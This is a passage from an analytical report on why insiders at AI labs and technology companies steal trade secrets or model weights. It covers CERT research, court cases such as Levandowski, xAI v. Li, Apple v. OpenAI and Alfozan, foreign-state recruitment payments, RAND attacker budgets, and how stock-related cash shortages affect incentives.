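|---|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Had helped to develop what they stole | 37% | 62% | 48% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Deceived the employer about it | 22% | 43% | 31% |

Moore and colleagues found that 65% of the insiders had already accepted another job or started a competing company by the time they stole. Outsiders had actively recruited only 25% of them for the theft, so most had apparently come up with the idea on their own. Ten of the 27 Entitled Independents had no particular plan for the material and took it in case they ever needed it.

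Very few insiders stole information in order to sell it, according to a chapter of *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* on InformIT. Most wanted an advantage in a new job or a business of their own, or meant to help a foreign company or government. The CERT researchers had expected to find financial motives and were "very wrong about that". Only 10% of the Ambitious Leader cases, or about two of the 21, involved selling the information to a competitor.

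Money may still have mattered to the thieves. Someone who takes a customer list to a new business hopes to earn more from it, and a better job usually comes with better pay. CERT's finding shows only that the thieves seldom sold the files for cash. Career advancement, which the older research on spies hardly measured, looks like the main motive for insider theft at companies.

The sample also makes sales of stolen files look rarer than they are. In some of the cases, the employer learned of the theft because the thief was openly marketing a rival product, such as at a trade show. A thief who sold files quietly and stayed in the job would not have been discovered this way. Moore and colleagues warn that nobody can generalise confidently from their 48 cases. They had no comparison group of people who changed jobs without taking anything, so the figures don't measure how common theft is among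 people who leave. The cases are also at least fifteen years old, and none involved a nine-figure job offer.

### Levandowski

Anthony Levandowski was already rich from his work at Google when he stole from it. He was an engineer on its self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, and Google paid him about $120 million in bonuses linked to the project's value. In December 2015 he downloaded thousands of confidential files. He resigned in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving lorry company, which Uber agreed to buy that August for a reported $680 million. Google paid the last of his bonuses at about the same time, so he did not lose that money by leaving.

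Waymo sued Uber in 2017. Waymo's lawyers told the court that Uber had granted Levandowski stock worth about $250 million. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets and fired Levandowski that May. A year after the suit began, Uber settled during the trial by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret, a document that tracked the car project's weekly progress, and admitted he had meant to use it to benefit himself and Uber. Prosecutors dropped the other 32 charges. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving it. Arbitrators had separately ordered him to pay Google about $179 million, mainly over how he had left the company and recruited colleagues. He filed for bankruptcy, and the parties later settled.

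The files could have been worth a great deal to Anthony Levandowski as a founder of Otto. Part of Uber's payment for the company depended on technical milestones, and a record of what Google had tried and what had gone wrong might have helped him reach them sooner. But Uber could get his expertise by hiring him, and it maintained that this was all it wanted. The case fits CERT's "Ambitious Leader" profile well, because he planned ahead, recruited colleagues and started a competing company.

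Uber also reduced his risk by promising, before it completed the purchase, to cover certain claims Google might bring against him over his conduct there. Uber later disputed that it owed him anything for the arbitration award. An acquirer can therefore replace a recruit's lost equity and also cover part of the recruit's legal liability, which is normally the only financial deterrent left after an employee resigns.

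### xAI and Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped to train Grok, its main AI model. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he received more than $4.7 million on 23 July 2025 from a sale of his shares that xAI had arranged. On 25 July he allegedly received another $2.2 million from a second sale, which xAI says it arranged at his request because it valued his work and wanted to keep him. The same day, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account. The complaint says he resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

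On his last day, 1 August, Li signed a statement that he had returned everything. xAI says it discovered the copying ten days later, in a routine review of security logs. It also alleges that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, and admitted deleting logs and renaming files to hide it.

Li made the $7 million by selling his own shares, with xAI's help. The complaint does not allege that anyone offered him money for the files. It states that he accepted OpenAI's offer before he resigned but gives no date, so it does not show whether the offer or the copying came first.

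At a hearing in September 2025, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order but argued that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) refers to a criminal investigation in its headline. By early December 2026, no charges had become public and no trial had tested xAI's account.

Judge Lin, who also handled this case, barred Li from any work on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of its files (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). The order temporarily gave xAI roughly the protection that a non-compete agreement would have given it in another state. Taking the files may have kept Li from doing his new job, even if he took them to help him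 in it.

xAI also sued OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, describes an allegation that Li opened the accounts holding Grok's source code from OpenAI's own network. xAI accused two other recruits as well, an engineer who had allegedly copied code and a finance executive who had allegedly taken a plan for expanding its data centres. OpenAI replied in its *Answer and Affirmative Defenses* that xAI's staff were leaving because of an unmanageable work schedule, and that many had left around the time Grok published a series of antisemitic posts.

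Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 and again, for good, in June. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Neither ruling decided whether Li had stolen anything. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees.

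If he did, it is hard to see what he expected to earn, since he already had the money and the job. xAI argues that the secrets could save a competitor billions of dollars, but that gain would go to the competitor, and Li might have gained only a quicker start and a good first impression. Like many of the thieves CERT studied, he may also have felt that the code was partly his, since he had worked on every part of the system.

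### Apple and OpenAI

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees who now work on OpenAI's devices. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device* (2026) identifies them as Chang Liu, a former senior electrical engineer, and Tang Yew Tan, a former vice president of product design. Apple alleges that they and OpenAI conspired to extract confidential information about its products, manufacturing and suppliers.

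The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026) reports Apple's claim that a former employee kept a company laptop, exploited a login fault to get into Apple's internal network and downloaded dozens of hardware files. By the end of August, Apple was claiming that a laptop proved that a former employee had used its files in work for OpenAI (Washenko, 2026, *Apple adds more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI*). Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple has accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information.

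OpenAI denies the allegations. It says it has no need for Apple's secrets and that Apple is trying to stop people from leaving by presenting ordinary job interviews as theft. Judge Edward Davila has been more receptive to Apple than Lin was to xAI. Claims Journal reports that at a hearing in October he said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's confidential information, but thought that inspecting every device would be too much to ask. OpenAI then offered not to use the information while the case continues, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). Later that month, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported an order that OpenAI give Apple details of how it recruits. The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027, according to *A trial date is set in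 Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle* (Sellers, 2026).

If someone did use Apple's files at OpenAI, the likely reward was success in a job they already had. Designing a new device means choosing materials, suppliers and tests, and Apple's files would contain answers that took years to find. Public reports don't give the size of OpenAI's offers to Liu and Tan or mention any separate payment for information.

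In mid-October OpenAI made the reverse accusation, telling the court that an employee who had returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI had taken more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026) dates the alleged transfer to 2 June 2026, the employee's last day. The files allegedly included images, engineering data and supplier information. OpenAI also claims that the employee later presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives.

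Apple says it has found no evidence for any of this. Its lawyers said they had found no OpenAI files where the employee stored work, and that the personal phone numbers OpenAI cited did not match the one the employee used at Apple. They also said nobody had told them of such a presentation, and that they had asked OpenAI for details. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps file claims of its own, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. No court has ruled on the allegation.

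After six months, an employee with an ordinary four-year grant has received at most about an eighth of the shares. The person OpenAI accuses was therefore giving up nearly all of the grant by leaving, whether or not they took any files. If the presentation took place, the reward may have been higher standing among senior colleagues at Apple, which PERSEREC's researchers would have classed as recognition.

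### More theft, or more departures?

Suppose 100 people leave a lab in an ordinary year and 3% of them take files, resulting in three thefts. If rivals' offers raise the number of departures to 300, there will be nine thefts, even though each leaver is no more likely to steal than before. If the offers also tempt more leavers to steal, so that 5% take files, there will be 15. To tell whether the offers made leavers more likely to steal or only increased departures, the lab has to know how many people left as well as how many stole.

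Apple's case allows a very rough estimate of that share. Apple has accused at least 13 people, including the two former employees it sued, and its lawyer said in court that only a few of about 400 people at OpenAI were "bad apples". Thirteen out of 400 is about 3%. The true figure could be lower, because the allegations are unproved, or higher, because Apple has not finished investigating. Testing the effect of large offers would also require an equivalent figure for people who left Apple for less generous employers, and there isn't one.

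The timing of thefts doesn't show whether a rival's offer caused them. People who steal because of an offer will do it after the offer arrives and before they lose access, but people who only want a copy of their own work will do it in the same few weeks, because they won't have another chance. CERT's finding that 56% of thieves stole within a month of resigning fits both explanations equally well.

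Its other findings suggest that departures lead to theft more than offers do. If offers usually caused theft, more of the thieves should have had an outsider urging them on, and fewer should have taken files with no plan for using them. The accusation against the employee who left an AI lab to return to Apple, if true, also supports this, because the leading labs are known for paying more than Apple.

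Any increase in theft is probably smaller than the recent lawsuits suggest. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers think fierce competition for engineers is leading AI companies to rely on such suits, partly because they have few other ways to protect their technology. A company that has just lost its best people to a rival has more reason to search their old laptops and to sue over what it finds.

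For most employees, a large offer seems to be more an occasion for theft than a cause of it. They already have the new job when they take the files, and the files add little to their pay. Founders and team leaders can have more to gain, because the value of their shares can depend on how soon a product works. Levandowski, the only person in these cases whose guilt a court has established, was in this group.

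## Can a foreign state outbid an AI lab?

Many governments could afford to make any AI lab employee rich. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund managed more than $900 billion at the end of 2024, about 20,000 times the average Anthropic employee's holding. A government also has less to fear from a California court than a rival company does, and it can shelter a thief who moves to its territory. Yet most known payments are smaller than what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year.

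### What a model is worth to a government

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 methods attackers might use to steal a model. These include bribing an employee, which the report groups with extortion and getting an agent hired. The report also sorts attackers into five levels, each with a rough budget for a single operation.

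| Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | days | $1,000 |
| Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | weeks | $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | months | $1 million |
| Capable state, ordinary operation | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

The budgets are benchmarks for planning a lab's defences, not estimates of what a government would spend on a bribe, which would be only one part of the operation.

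Staff wealth has outgrown the smaller budgets since then. The $10 million that RAND allowed for a capable state's ordinary operation is now less than a quarter of the average holding at Anthropic. The $1 billion budget would still cover about 22 such holdings, and a buyer would not need to match a thief's entire wealth, because the thief would usually keep any vested shares. In the deterrence model, even a researcher with a 90% chance of being caught would break even with a payment of $135 million.

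Later estimates suggest that the secrets are very valuable. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that some AI secrets worth $100 million were a few lines of code. He was asking for more government help against spying, so he had a reason to pick a striking number. Later that year the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and development. Only a minority of this went on the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest went on experiments and other research. Someone who steals the weights gets the result of the final run but not what the lab learned from its experiments.

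Much of what a government gains by stealing a model is time. Suppose a country's own labs spend $10 billion a year and are six months behind. Stolen weights that closed the gap at once would save them about $5 billion of work. If it took two months to get the model running, only four months of the advantage would be left, worth about $3.3 billion, because the country's own labs would match the stolen model after six months. Military uses could make the time saved worth far more than the spending it replaces, while a shortage of chips to run the model could make it worth much less.

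Some governments also have lawful ways to get much of what they want. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, bought a stake in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Gulf governments can pay to use these companies' models too. Chinese companies can't, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China, so stolen weights would be worth more there. But Chinese companies may have a cheaper substitute in distillation, training one model on another's answers, which produces an imperfect copy but doesn't require bribing an engineer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.

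Banerjee, who writes on AI security, doubts with good reason that stolen weights have much resale value. Few customers own enough chips to run a leading model, and a company that openly offered a stolen one would risk a lawsuit. Most people who want a powerful model can pay the lab a small fee for each use or download a slightly weaker one for free. The first buyer could also undercut the thief by selling copies.

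These objections matter less to a government, which would use the weights itself and need not admit to having them. But they may leave the thief with only one or two possible buyers, so even if the weights would save a government $3 billion, it would not need to offer close to that much.

### What technology workers have received

The clearest case of a state paying an insider at an American technology company is the Saudi infiltration of Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. In late 2014 an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, gave Abouammo a luxury watch. Over the following months Abouammo looked up the email addresses and phone numbers of critics of the Saudi government. The aide sent $200,000 to a bank account in Lebanon in the name of Abouammo's father. Abouammo's lawyers said he had only done his job, but in 2022 a jury convicted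 him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, including $42,000 for the watch.

An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. The Supreme Court later took up a narrower question, whether San Francisco was the right place to try him for falsifying a record.

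The $242,000 is a little over two months of average pay at Anthropic in 2026. Prosecutors accused a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up more than 6,000 accounts. Alzabarah, an engineer and Saudi citizen, flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and has not been tried.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, took material much closer to an AI lab's secrets. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he uploaded more than a thousand files to a personal account. They described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large AI models. In June 2022, the head of a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800), plus an annual bonus and shares. The salary came to about $178,000 a year, probably less than Google paid him in salary and stock.

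Ding's uploads began about three weeks before the first emails about the job that prosecutors cited, so the offer may not have prompted them. While still employed at Google, he spent several months in China raising money for the start-up, then founded his own company in Shanghai and became its chief executive. He told investors in a document that his team had experience with Google's computing platform and only needed to reproduce and improve it. If the company had succeeded, his shares could have been worth far more than the salary.

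Ding's lawyer argued that the files were not trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge upheld the conviction for stealing trade secrets but granted a partial acquittal, according to Law360. Each trade secret count carries up to ten years in prison.

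Two older European cases involved larger sums. Dejan Karabasevic was an engineer in Austria for American Superconductor, which wrote control software for wind turbines. In 2011 he gave its code to Sinovel, a partly state-owned Chinese turbine maker, which had promised him a contract worth about $1.7 million over several years. He had recently been demoted and divorced. He pleaded guilty in Austria, and an American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. Prosecutors put American Superconductor's losses at more than $550 million, and the promised contract was worth about 0.3% of that.

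Germany's foreign intelligence service paid much more to Heinrich Kieber, a former technician at the Liechtenstein bank LGT. It reportedly gave him between €4 million and €5 million for data on clients who were hiding money from the tax authorities.

| Insider | Buyer or employer | Payment or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Saudi official | $200,000 and a watch |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Chinese start-up | about $178,000 a year, a bonus and shares |
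| Dejan Karabasevic, American Superconductor | Sinovel | about $1.7 million over several years |
| Heinrich Kieber, LGT | German intelligence | €4–5 million |

Kieber could bargain better than most thieves because his buyer could check what he was selling. A few sample accounts would show whether the data were real and roughly how much tax the clients owed. Model weights are harder to check. A small piece of the file means nothing by itself, and demonstrating a released model proves little, because any paying customer could do the same. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers do not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. A thief also cannot sue a buyer who takes the weights and refuses to pay.

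### Recruiting in the open

Governments can hire people who know secrets instead of buying the secrets from them. China's best-known recruitment scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered scientists working abroad a post in China, a bonus of about 1 million yuan ($150,000) and several million more for research. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that the plan had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. In 2023 Reuters described a successor, Qiming, which typically gave recruits a signing bonus of 3–5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home.

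Joining such a programme is not in itself a crime in the United States, but hiding it from an employer or a government funder can lead to criminal charges. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, agreed to work part-time for a university in Wuhan for up to $50,000 a month plus living expenses. In 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to the authorities about it and of tax offences, but prosecutors never accused him of passing on secrets. He told FBI agents that he had wanted recognition for his work, and mentioned the Nobel Prize.

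A talent programme can also reward theft. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, took formulas for the coatings inside drink cans. The formulas had cost their owners nearly $120 million to develop. She planned to make the coatings in China with a local company, and applied to Thousand Talents as part of the plan. A jury convicted her in 2021 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. An appeals court later upheld the convictions but ordered resentencing. Ding also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, and wrote that he would help China match the rest of the world in computing infrastructure.

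Chinese companies now offer AI researchers more than these programmes do. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Tencent, which owns WeChat, had hired the OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu, in a market where pay could reach 100 million yuan (about $14 million). Tencent called the report a rumour, but three months later it named Yao its chief AI scientist. Nobody has accused him of taking anything. Meta's largest reported offers were many times higher, so Chinese companies cannot count on pay alone to attract such people.

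The Gulf states recruit openly too. *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem* (Al-Kinani, 2026) describes visits by the Saudi communications minister to OpenAI, Dell and venture capital firms to attract investment and expertise. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not tax salaries, so a salary of $500,000 there can leave an employee with almost as much as $1 million in California. American citizens and permanent residents benefit less, because the United States taxes their income wherever they earn it.

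Someone at a lab who talks to a Saudi investor or a Chinese recruiter is usually not breaking the law, and the lab cannot easily identify the few contacts that might lead to theft.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors say OpenAI's staff found a hidden recorder on 30 September in a room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to attend those meetings. The charge carries up to five years in prison and has not yet gone to trial.

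凤凰网's *揭秘被FBI逮捕的OpenAI员工* (2026), which relays a *Fortune* article, says Alfozan came to the United States in 2011 to study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and became a permanent resident in 2020. He worked at Microsoft and Meta before OpenAI hired him in July 2025. Five months earlier, RAED Ventures, a Saudi investment firm, had named him as one of about 20 venture partners, who help such firms find and advise start-ups.

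The evidence about Alfozan's motives comes mainly from a memo that prosecutors filed on 18 October to keep him in jail. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors allege in it that an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family wrote to him often in 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. The royal told him about a new Saudi AI initiative and tried several times to recruit him. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than America did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors take as agreement. The royal also asked when he would leave OpenAI, and Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not go until his stock vested.

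The memo also describes a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, which listed finding a flat, a job for Alfozan's wife and a Saudi passport for his son. Alfozan was due to begin parental leave with a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia on 12 October. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that after his arrest his wife and baby son left without him, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had allegedly bought.

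Prosecutors have not committed to a motive. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes their argument that the engineer's conduct was criminal whether he meant "to enrich himself by enhancing his own business prospects", to help a foreign government, or both. Because he also advised an investment firm, the two motives could be hard to separate. The same recording about OpenAI's plans could help him choose start-ups, impress a future employer in Riyadh and serve the Saudi state.

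OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and referred the matter to the FBI. After the arrest, the company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

His lawyers deny that he is a flight risk and dispute any suggestion of spying. Soon after the arrest, one of them said he had come to America with a dream (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). Magistrate judge Alex Tse nevertheless ordered him held on 19 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his whole bond, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque, The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports. The offer is weak evidence of spying, because Saudi officials have also paid bail for citizens accused of ordinary crimes, including a student in Oregon who fled in 2017 before his trial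 over a fatal road accident.

In November, Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, filed a motion for his client's release, saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026, summarising a CNBC report). Prosecutors responded that month that Alfozan was still a flight risk and that Rizk was wrong to assume their investigation was over. They have also said they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer, that dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, and that many included discussions of what may be trade secrets. They also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*,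 2026).

On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. He was to pay half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

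The alleged reply about vesting is the most direct statement in any of these cases about the effect of unvested equity. If it was sincere, OpenAI's shares kept an engineer from leaving for another job, as employers intend. But he may have had no intention of moving and used vesting as an inoffensive excuse to put off a persistent and powerful acquaintance. If the other allegations are also true, the shares kept him at OpenAI but did not prevent him from acting dishonestly there.

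Alfozan's grant is not public. If it vested evenly over four years, nearly a third would have vested by the time of his arrest, and he could have lost the rest if convicted of secretly recording his employer. Employees on paid leave often continue to vest, so leaving on a one-way ticket might not have stopped his vesting immediately. Prosecutors have not publicly estimated the value of what he hoped to gain. They describe a recruiter, a job and help with travel, but no fee for the recordings.

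### Titles, families and threats

A government can offer an engineer a more senior position than a lab can. Only a handful of Anthropic's employees can lead its research. In a country with few experienced AI engineers, a mid-level employee of an American lab might run a national institute. Ding went from being one of many thousands of engineers at Google to being a chief executive. To keep him by raising his salary, Google would have had to offer enough to outweigh a title it could not give him.

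Family and attachment to a country affect how much a foreign state would have to pay an insider. Someone who took $100 million from a foreign government could hardly spend it in San Francisco, where the bank, the tax authorities and the neighbours would wonder where it came from. To spend it safely, they would have to move, probably for good, to the country that paid. An engineer with children at school in California and no ties to that country might refuse any amount. An engineer who already planned to return there, near parents and old friends, would give up much less and might accept a small fraction of the sum.

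A government can therefore sometimes get something for a modest salary that someone without ties to the country wouldn't sell for a fortune. This overlaps with the divided loyalties that espionage researchers describe, but the insider may simply want to live in the country and have no wish to help its government.

Foreign ties are still a poor reason to suspect someone. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Almost none of these people will ever steal anything, and many left their home country because they preferred to live elsewhere. The US Justice Department ended the China Initiative, its 2018–2022 programme against Chinese economic espionage, after several prosecutions of academics collapsed and critics accused it of bias. A lab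 that treated a third of its researchers as possible spies would give them a grievance and might lose them to a competitor.

Governments can also threaten people, which costs less than paying them. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada whose Twitter account was among those Alzabarah allegedly looked up, said in 2018 that the Saudi authorities had arrested two of his brothers to silence him. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese engineer abroad may have parents in China whom officials could threaten. Owning a lot of shares doesn't protect an employee from this pressure, though it may help them pay to move relatives abroad if the government lets those relatives leave.

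### Why the known payments are small

A government needs only one insider, so it can look for the cheapest. Suppose 200 people at a lab have access to a secret. If 199 would refuse anything under $50 million and one would accept $200,000, the government can buy the secret for $200,000. The average employee's wealth has almost no effect on that price. The cheapest insider might be a contractor with no shares, a resentful engineer or someone who already wants to move to the buyer's country, and intelligence officers have time to find that person.

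Like Kampiles, who sold the satellite manual for $3,000, Abouammo probably had little idea what his material was worth to the buyer. He also had less bargaining power after the first delivery, because the Saudis could have exposed him. An employee who has broken the law for a foreign government can't complain about the price or safely stop.

Large payments are also dangerous for the buyer. An engineer who suddenly has $20 million from an unknown source attracts attention, and an intelligence service that wants information over many years will prefer to spread out the payments. A job in the buyer's country avoids much of this problem, because a salary looks normal and the employer can stop paying it if the recruit disappoints.

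Some governments do pay millions when they know exactly what they are getting. The FBI reportedly paid a former Russian intelligence officer $7 million for the file that exposed Robert Hanssen as a spy in 2001. American investigators had been trying to identify the spy for years, and they could check the file against what they already knew. If a government becomes equally sure that an engineer can deliver working weights of a model it cannot build itself, it might offer much more than technology workers have been paid in earlier cases.

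High offers do not always succeed, either. In 2020 a Russian, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million, more than Abouammo received, to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported the offer, and Kriuchkov pleaded guilty the following year. He was working with criminals who planned to extort money from Tesla, and prosecutors did not say that a government was behind him.

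The public record may also leave out the biggest deals. Abouammo stayed in the United States, where the FBI could question him and trace his bank transfers, while Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before anyone could arrest him. A government that paid an engineer $50 million and moved them and their family abroad would want to avoid a trial and keep the payment secret, and the lab might never learn that its weights had been stolen.

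## What happens when employees are short of cash or suddenly rich?

Someone trying to recruit an insider for the least money will want an employee who needs cash soon. At an AI lab, that employee may own shares worth millions, but they can't use them to pay a mortgage or tax bill until somebody buys the shares. A year later, the same employee might sell $10 million of stock in one day. The sale would end their need for money, but it would also change how much they fear being fired and how easily they could leave.

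### Rich on paper

Employees of a private company live on their salaries between share sales, which may be years apart. An engineer who expects a tender offer in the spring may take on a mortgage too large for their salary alone, and the company may then postpone the sale.

Tax can make the shortage worse, because American law often taxes equity before the employee has sold any of it. An employee who exercises most types of stock options owes income tax on the difference between the exercise price and the shares' value that day. Incentive stock options, which many start-ups grant, avoid ordinary income tax at exercise. But the gain still counts towards the alternative minimum tax, a second way of calculating a high earner's bill, and payment is due the following April.

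Exercising options years before selling the shares can make sense, because holding the shares longer can lower the eventual tax rate. People who resign often have to exercise soon or lose their options, since many companies cancel vested options about 90 days after an employee leaves. Paying to exercise them may leave a person short of cash in the same weeks that unvested equity stops being a reason to stay honest.

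Suppose Ben, an engineer at a private AI company, has 50,000 vested incentive stock options with an exercise price of $2. In March, when the company values its shares at $60, he pays $100,000 to exercise them, leaving him with $300,000 in savings. His paper gain is $2.9 million, and at a combined federal and Californian rate of about 35%, he will owe roughly $1 million in tax on it the following April. He also borrows $500,000 against the shares for a house deposit, from a lender that requires the loan to stay below 30% of the shares' value. Over the winter, a competitor releases a better model, and the shares fall by 60% to $24.

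| | March | The following April |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| Savings | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Ben's stake in the house | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Tax owed | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loan | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Net wealth | $2.3 million | $500,000 |
| Cash he has to find at once | none | $1.14 million |

The tax stays the same because it depends on what the shares were worth when Ben exercised the options. The loan has risen to 42% of their value, so the lender wants $140,000 back. Ben is still worth half a million dollars, but he needs $840,000 more than he has in the bank, and the next tender offer is in the autumn.

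He can ask the tax authority for a payment plan, sell his house or borrow from relatives, and most people in his position would presumably do something like this. He may also get some of the tax back as credits in later years, but that won't help him pay the bill in April. $1 million in cash from a stranger would therefore be worth far more to him now than it would have been a year ago.

The fall in the share price also weakens the deterrent. The hypothetical researcher with $6 million in unvested shares and a 30% chance of being caught had a break-even gain of $6.4 million. If the shares lost 60% of their value, the unvested shares would be worth $2.4 million and the break-even gain would fall to $4.9 million. Employees with debts would therefore have less to lose by stealing just when they most needed money.

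In 2000 and 2001, many employees of internet companies owed more tax on their stock options than their shares were worth. They had exercised incentive stock options near the top of the market and kept the shares, which had lost most of their value by the time the tax was due. Congress cancelled the remaining unpaid tax bills in 2008. Nobody appears to have studied whether these employees stole from their employers more than others did.

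RSUs can cause a smaller version of the problem. If a private company's RSUs don't convert to shares until it lists on the stock market, years of vested units may convert at once, and all of them count as income. The company normally withholds some shares to cover the tax, but the standard federal withholding rate on the first $1 million of such pay in a year is 22%, well below the top tax rate of 37%. An engineer with a salary of $300,000 who receives $900,000 in shares would owe roughly $130,000 more the following April. A lock-up might prevent the engineer from selling enough shares to pay it, and many lock-ups also forbid borrowing against the shares.

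Share prices can move a long way while staff wait to sell. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen 21% by the close on 20 November 2026. According to MarketWatch, lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including options and other awards, about 18 times as many as changed hands on the first day. It warns that the price may drift lower as holders become free to sell. An employee who buys a house in December, counting on shares they cannot sell until February, is therefore taking a considerable risk.

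### House prices and misconduct

Some of the best evidence on whether money trouble at home leads to dishonesty at work comes from research on American financial advisers, who, like lab staff, are professionals with access to something valuable. In *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct*, Dimmock, Gerken and van Alfen (2021) used advisers' home addresses to track the value of their houses. They compared changes in each adviser's conduct with changes among advisers at the same firm who lived in the same ZIP code.

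Suppose two such advisers have clean records, and then one's house loses a fifth of its value while the other's holds steady. If only the first begins to cheat customers, neither a local downturn nor the firm's culture can easily explain the difference, since the two advisers share both. A permanently dishonest character cannot explain the change either, because the researchers compared each adviser with their own past.

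*Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* found that misconduct was more common when an adviser's housing returns were worse. An earlier summary of the paper attributes part of the increase to deliberate acts such as churning, which means trading a customer's investments needlessly to earn commissions.

The relationship also appeared in misconduct against customers in other states, whose houses would not be expected to lose value at the same time as the adviser's. It is therefore unlikely to have arisen only because customers who had lost money on their own houses complained more.

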